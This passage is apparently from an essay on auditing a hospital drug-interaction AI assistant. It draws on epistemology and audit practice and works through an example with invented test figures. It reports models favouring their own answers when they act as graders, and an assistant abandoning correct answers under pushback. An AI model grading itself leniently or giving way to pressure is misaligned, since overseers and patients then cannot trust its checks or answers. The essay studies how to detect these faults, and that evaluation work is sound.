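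*Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* (Walker, 2022) defines uniqueness as the view that a body of evidence allows at most one rational response. Permissivism denies this. One argument for permissivism is that no formula settles how much a few case reports should count against years of uneventful use. A defender of uniqueness can reply that an auditor would have no reason to prefer her own verdict if the evidence allowed either one. Another possible reply is that two rational auditors who disagree must have different background knowledge. On either view, a written standard for weighing case reports would reduce the room for disagreement, but it is unlikely to cover every case.

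Philosophers also disagree about how auditors who reach different conclusions should respond to each other. In a case from David Christensen, friends split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another, who is equally good at arithmetic, gets $45. According to the Equal Weight View, each should consider the two answers about equally likely, rather than settle on $44, which neither calculated. Neither may dismiss the other's answer merely because it differs from her own. On this view, if one auditor is 70% confident that the assistant's answer was justified and the other is 30% confident, both should move to 50%.

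Defenders of the Steadfast View think it can be reasonable to keep your verdict when a colleague disagrees. One argument is that her verdict isn't new evidence about the drugs, because she based it on the same documents, and counting both verdicts would count those documents twice. But her verdict is still evidence that someone has misread them. Giving both verdicts equal weight therefore seems the better starting point for an audit, at least until both auditors have rechecked their work and a third has graded the answer without knowing their verdicts. If they still disagree, the report should give both verdicts and explain why they differ, since an average of 50% would hide this.

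The hospital can't suspend judgment in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can withhold belief about a claim, but declining to decide on an action amounts to not taking it. If the hospital leaves the assistant running while the auditors argue, it has chosen to keep using the assistant.

### A system that certifies itself

Roxanne, who concluded that her petrol gauge was reliable by trusting its own readings, is the standard example of bootstrapping. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, explains the fault by defining a "no-lose investigation". It meets three conditions:

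1. The claim isn't justified for the investigator at the start.
2. She knows in advance that the investigation won't justify her in believing the claim false.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

In Titelbaum's example, a king wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so even true ones shouldn't convince him. Titelbaum argues that, apart from special cases such as memory loss, a correct theory of justification can't allow such investigations to succeed.

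A model that grades its own answers can catch an occasional slip, but it may favour its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model in one medical comparison ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models also favoured other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not.

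Models often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent graders would. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes are equivalent to about k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, no number of models would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent votes.

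Choosing a checker from another developer reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two graders that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so the two most accurate models may not be the best pair.

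Titelbaum notes that philosophers have said very little about what makes a check independent. For an audit, it seems enough to measure how often the second model catches the first model's errors. Pharmacists could collect 200 wrong answers from the hospital assistant and count how many the second model flags. If it catches 80% of other systems' errors but only 40% of the assistant's, the two share blind spots, and the correction formula should use 40%. A checker that looks up the reference entry is likely to be more independent than one that recalls the answer from training, regardless of who built it.

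Someone still has to trust the pharmacists. Titelbaum cites James Van Cleve's argument that any theory ruling out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. An auditor can't verify every check with another one, but she can insist that each check be capable of producing an unfavourable result.

### The Epistemic Suite

*The Epistemic Suite* (Kelly, 2025) doesn't resolve disagreement into a single verdict. It provides twenty "lenses" for examining an AI system's output. One is for finding confidence that the evidence doesn't warrant, such as "the patient will experience" where "may" would be right, and another is for finding fabricated sources and similar errors. The lenses produce flags, notes, maps of contradictions and records of when the analysis stopped, which people then interpret. Any conflicts between lenses are kept on the record.

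This has some value for an audit, since a single score could hide a conflict between good citations and poor calibration. But a person uses the Suite by pasting its instructions into a language model, which then produces the flags. If that model also wrote the answer, it is checking its own work. Kelly partly anticipates this objection by treating a model's claim to have applied a lens as something to examine, not as evidence. The flags need the same treatment, and the practitioner still has to find out which are right.

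Kelly also judges the Suite by whether it reveals hidden problems and slows hasty judgment, and rejects accuracy as the measure of its success. Stopping or refusing to analyse an output can also count as success. Kelly accepts that the Suite can fail, for example when a model merely imitates its vocabulary or when people use it so much that it interferes with judgment. But a tool that flagged answers at random might also reveal a few problems and slow people down.

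A hospital could test the Suite by mixing answers with known faults among sound ones and measuring what share of each it flags. Pharmacists could use those two rates to decide whether its flags are worth their time. Without them, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe can't tell whether a flag on an answer about two drugs makes that answer any less likely to be right.

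## Combining the criteria in one audit opinion

The results of an auditor's tests can conflict even when she knows how accurate each test is. Suppose the hospital needs one opinion on each of three versions of its assistant. One answers 99% of its questions correctly from memory but shows no sources. Another supports nearly every claim with a real passage, but the passages come from an outdated reference work and a quarter of its answers are wrong. A third is accurate and well cited but often abandons correct answers when a doctor asks, "Are you sure?"

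### Theories that join reliability and evidence

A reliabilist would favour the version with no sources, because it is nearly always right. An evidentialist might favour the one with the outdated reference work, because its answers fit the evidence it has. Several philosophers have tried to combine the two views.

In "An Internalist Externalism" (1988), William Alston held that a justified belief rests on an adequate ground. The believer must be able to become aware of the ground, as internalists want. The ground must also make the belief likely to be true, but the believer need not know that it does. Stronger reasons to the contrary can override the justification.

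Juan Comesaña's evidentialist reliabilism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, sets three conditions for a justified belief. The believer must have some evidence, the belief must be based on that evidence, and forming this belief on this evidence must be a reliable type of process. If the evidence includes other beliefs, those must be justified too. Comesaña hopes this also solves the generality problem, because the evidence determines the type of process. For the hospital assistant, though, "answering that A and B are safe because of this entry" is too narrow a type to have a useful error rate, so an auditor would have to widen it to include answers based on similar entries.

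Goldman proposed his own synthesis in 2011. In a simple version, a belief is justified if the believer's total evidence supports it and a reliable process produced it.

The table applies the three theories to five ways the assistant might have reached the answer "safe together". Only the text in the model's context counts as evidence here.

| How the assistant reached its answer | Alston | Comesaña | Goldman (simple version) |
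|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled it reliably, with nothing retrieved | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Relied on an entry of a kind that is often wrong | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Recalled it reliably, then cited an entry that agreed | Unjustified | Unjustified | Justified |
| Relied on three reassuring passages and ignored two stronger reports of bleeding | Unjustified | Justified, if answers based on such passages are usually right | Unjustified |
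| Relied on a good entry, but would give way to "Are you sure?" | Justified | Justified | Justified |

The answer with the added citation counts as justified on the simple version of Goldman's view, which doesn't require any connection between the evidence and the process. Comesaña's conditions require a connection, but they don't cover evidence that the believer has and ignores. An auditor can use both by requiring that an answer be based on good evidence and fit everything the assistant retrieved.

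None of the theories gives an auditor grounds to object to the fragile assistant. A similar problem arises in the case of Henry, who looks from the road at the only real barn in an area full of convincing façades. He has visual evidence and good eyesight, but he could easily have looked at a façade, so many philosophers deny that he knows he is seeing a barn. Duncan Pritchard handles the case by adding safety as a separate condition for knowledge. An auditor likewise needs a separate test for fragility. She should also assess the assistant's answer before the doctor's objection separately from its answer afterward, since only the later answer results from pressure.

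All these verdicts concern the assistant's own grounds, not those of a doctor who has seen its test results.

An auditor can also combine calibration with evidence. Weng Hong Tang requires confidence to match the probability of being right given the grounds for the belief. The assistant that prints "96.8% sure" under every answer fails this requirement, even though it is perfectly calibrated on the wards.

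### Three rules of combination

An auditor could require a system to meet every criterion, let a strong result on one make up for a weak result on another, or set a minimum for each and weigh the rest. The next table gives invented scores for the three versions of the assistant and a fourth with no serious weakness.

| Version | Correct answers | Claims fully supported by citations | Right answers kept when challenged | Average |
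|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 99% | 0% | 95% | 65% |
| Outdated reference work | 75% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| Gives way to objections | 97% | 95% | 60% | 84% |
| No serious weakness | 96% | 88% | 92% | 92% |

If the hospital requires 90% on every criterion, all four versions fail, including the last, which misses by two points on citations. If it requires only an average of 80%, it accepts an assistant that gets one answer in four wrong. With a minimum of 80% on each criterion and an average of at least 90%, only the version with no serious weakness passes.

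Requiring a system to meet every criterion limits the risk of passing a bad one. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a system that misses that test's limit, then a system that misses any limit has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests, however many there are. But the requirement also makes good systems fail more often. A good system with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

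Averaging assumes that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. In the table, a point of citation support makes up for a point of accuracy, and it is hard to see why a patient should accept that. Durán's reliability indicators, which have no set weights, leave the same problem unsolved.

Still, extensive testing can partly make up for missing sources, for example in software that identifies a tablet from a photograph, where there may be no document to cite. Good citations can't make up for frequent errors in the same way, at least when users won't read the sources. A minimum on each criterion, set separately for each use, therefore seems the best of the three rules.

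### What financial auditing offers

Financial auditors have long had to combine mixed findings into one opinion. Their standards require evidence to be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). A vendor's 10,000 test questions may be plentiful, but they aren't appropriate evidence if they don't resemble the ones ward doctors ask. Five real ward questions about rare pairs would be relevant, but too few.

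The auditor also states how much assurance she gives. With reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, she states a positive conclusion, for example that the accounts are fairly presented. With limited assurance, she does less work and reports only that she found nothing to suggest a material error. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on the report. In the earlier example with five citations, the false claim that patients with kidney disease need no change of dose is material, but the irrelevant citation about taking a drug with food probably isn't.

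An auditor who finds no material problem gives an unqualified opinion. Otherwise, she has three options:

- A qualified opinion says that the accounts are sound except for a stated matter. The hospital's auditor could use one if the assistant failed only on rare pairs.
- An adverse opinion says that the problems are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading. An assistant that was often wrong about every type of pair would deserve one.
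- A disclaimer says that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion, as might happen if the hospital had kept no logs.

These categories help an auditor report her findings, but she also needs criteria to judge them by. Financial auditors can compare accounts with established accounting standards.

### Whether existing AI instruments supply the criteria

The main AI audit instruments cover subjects other than whether knowledge claims are justified. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for organisations that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). Its co-publisher, IEC (2025), says the standard supports "the demonstration of competence, consistency and reliability" by those certifiers. A certificate under this scheme covers how a company manages its AI, so it doesn't establish that a particular product's answers are adequately justified.

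Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing.

| Level | Typical duration | Typical access and methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, some internal information, written statements from the company |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Training and testing logs, internal documents, staff interviews, reruns of some company tests |
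| 3, high | Several years | Full access to the models and authority to examine any area |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams |

A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that a company's safeguards are very poor. Audits at the two lower levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. By January 2026, auditors had tried level 1, and Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. An auditor of knowledge claims could borrow these levels, but they don't include limits for error rates or citation support.

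The law is little more help. In the same month, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that nobody was forcing AI companies to run safety evaluations or report them to a particular standard. Newer state laws may require audits of frontier developers, and the hospital's auditor should check what any such audit covers. An audit of a developer's cyberattack defenses, for example, wouldn't show whether the hospital's assistant is right about drug interactions.

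### Two broader frameworks

The March 2026 proposal by Marchal and colleagues at Google comes closer to an audit of knowledge claims. It asks for three properties in AI systems that gather and produce knowledge:

- Demonstrable competence includes accuracy in a field and the ability to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. A system should also update related claims when it learns something new. For example, one that learns there is a new pope should revise what it says about the Church's views where necessary.
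- Falsifiability means that others can check a claim and show it to be wrong. The system should provide the evidence behind its conclusion, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold.
- Epistemically virtuous behaviour includes truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and willingness to revise beliefs. Marchal and colleagues judge this by what the system reliably does, whatever its internal states.

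To test for falsifiability at the hospital, the auditor can ask the assistant what evidence would change its answer, then supply that evidence in a new session and see whether the answer changes. If the auditor only asked the question, a model could pass by naming plausible conditions that don't affect its answers.

The proposal sets no pass marks. Marchal and colleagues want public stakeholders to decide what level of error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine. They concede that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that methods for inspecting its internal workings may not scale to the largest models. Users may also ignore detailed explanations, or trust the system more just because it offers them.

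Mökander and colleagues propose that audits of the company, the model and the application should each use the others' results. A model audit might show that the model is weak on rare drugs, and the hospital could then test those more heavily. If the hospital found that the assistant ignored safety notices, the vendor's auditor could check whether the fault lay in the model. But the framework covers ethical, legal and technical risks in general, so it doesn't define adequate grounds for a claim. They also leave open who should conduct the audits and how to make sure that anyone acts on the results.

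### The hospital audit: scope and tests

The auditor therefore has to set the criteria with the hospital. Zhao suggests stating the users, the unit of assessment, what counts as a failure, the statistical limit and the conditions under which the claim holds. In the hospital example, the claim could be that, for each type of drug pair, fewer than 10% of the current assistant version's answers to ward doctors are wrong, at 95% confidence.

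The 10% limit depends on how the hospital uses the answers. Suppose the hospital judges that an average wrong answer does 90 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Pharmacists review every prescription without using the assistant and catch 90% of its errors. This reduces the ratio to 9, so the assistant must be at least 90% accurate to do as much good as harm.

The auditor first confirms that the test system has the same model, instructions and search software as the one on the wards. She then draws 1,000 questions at random from the ward logs, each about a different pair, and asks the assistant each one in a new session. Two pharmacists grade the answers separately, and a third settles disagreements. The accuracy, confidence and challenge results in the table come from the earlier illustrations, while the limits and the other results are newly invented.

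| Test | Limit | Result | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common pairs | 10% | 1% (7 of 700) | 1.9% |
| Wrong answers, uncommon pairs | 10% | 4% (10 of 250) | 6.7% |
| Wrong answers, rare pairs | 10% | 30% (15 of 50) | 42% |
| Overconfidence, common pairs | 5 points | 0 points | 0.9 points |
| Overconfidence, uncommon pairs | 5 points | 2 points | 4.7 points |
| Overconfidence, rare pairs | 5 points | 20 points | 32 points |
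| Important claims that the citation doesn't fully support, common and uncommon pairs | 10% | 5% (10 of 200) | 8.3% |
| Answers that ignore a rewritten entry, common and uncommon pairs | 20% | 8% (16 of 200) | 12% |
| Failures in use, including challenges, all pairs | 10% | 5.2% | 7% |

Common and uncommon pairs meet every limit. Rare pairs clearly fail. The sample contains only 50 of them, but the lower 95% bound on their error rate is still about 19%. The failure rate in use applies to the wards as a whole. The auditor shouldn't apply it to uncommon pairs alone, because Huang and Zhang found that models gave way more often on questions where their own answers varied.

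### What the auditor may assert

The auditor has to exclude rare pairs from her favourable finding. Without them, the assistant got 17 of 950 plain questions wrong, or 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.7%. But the exclusion protects patients only if doctors can tell which pairs are rare. The hospital could have the software decline questions about any pair on a list of rare ones. The auditor would then need to test whether it does so reliably.

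Serious errors also need a separate finding. Suppose none of the 17 wrong answers called a dangerous pair safe. With no such errors in 950 questions, the auditor can conclude only that their rate is below about 0.31%, and that bound is more than thirty times the hospital's limit of one in 10,000. She can't say whether the assistant meets the limit, so her opinion doesn't support letting the assistant replace the pharmacists' review.

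Her opinion might read:

> The assistant's answers to ward doctors' questions about pairs of drugs rested on adequate grounds for use with a pharmacist's review of every prescription, except for its answers about rare pairs. Doctors should not rely on those answers, whatever confidence the assistant states. The auditor gives no opinion on whether the assistant calls a dangerous pair safe less than once in 10,000 questions. She did not examine the specialist clinic, use by patients, or questions about anything other than pairs of drugs.

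This is a qualified opinion with a disclaimer on serious errors. It doesn't certify that any particular answer is true. The auditor needs to make a separate finding on the night-shift exchange, based on its log. If the pair was common, the assistant had retrieved the current entry, and its answer changed when she altered that entry, she could reasonably find that the answer was justified when the assistant gave it. If the pair was rare and the assistant had recalled the answer from training, she should find it unjustified, even though the patient is fine.

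### Which changes void the opinion

Zhao distinguishes between changes to the service, changes to how it is used, and changes to how assessors measure it. Each can invalidate a different part of an assessment, so the hospital's opinion should have an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner.

| Change | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or search software | All the results lapse until the auditor repeats the tests |
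| Move to a different reference work | The same |
| Ward doctors ask about more uncommon pairs | The overall error rates lapse, but the rates for each type of pair still hold |
| The specialist clinic adopts the assistant | The ward opinion still holds but doesn't cover the clinic |
| Pharmacists find a mistake in their answer key | The auditor regrades the saved answers |
| Pharmacists stop reviewing every prescription | The 10% limit no longer applies, and the favourable opinion lapses |

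If the pharmacists stopped their reviews, the harm ratio would return to 90 and the highest acceptable error rate would fall from 10% to about 1.1%. Uncommon pairs would then fail because their error rate is 4%. Common pairs have an estimated error rate of 1%, but the upper bound of 1.9% is above the new limit, so the evidence would no longer support relying on those answers either. The hospital would lose its favourable opinion on both types of pair even though the assistant had not changed.
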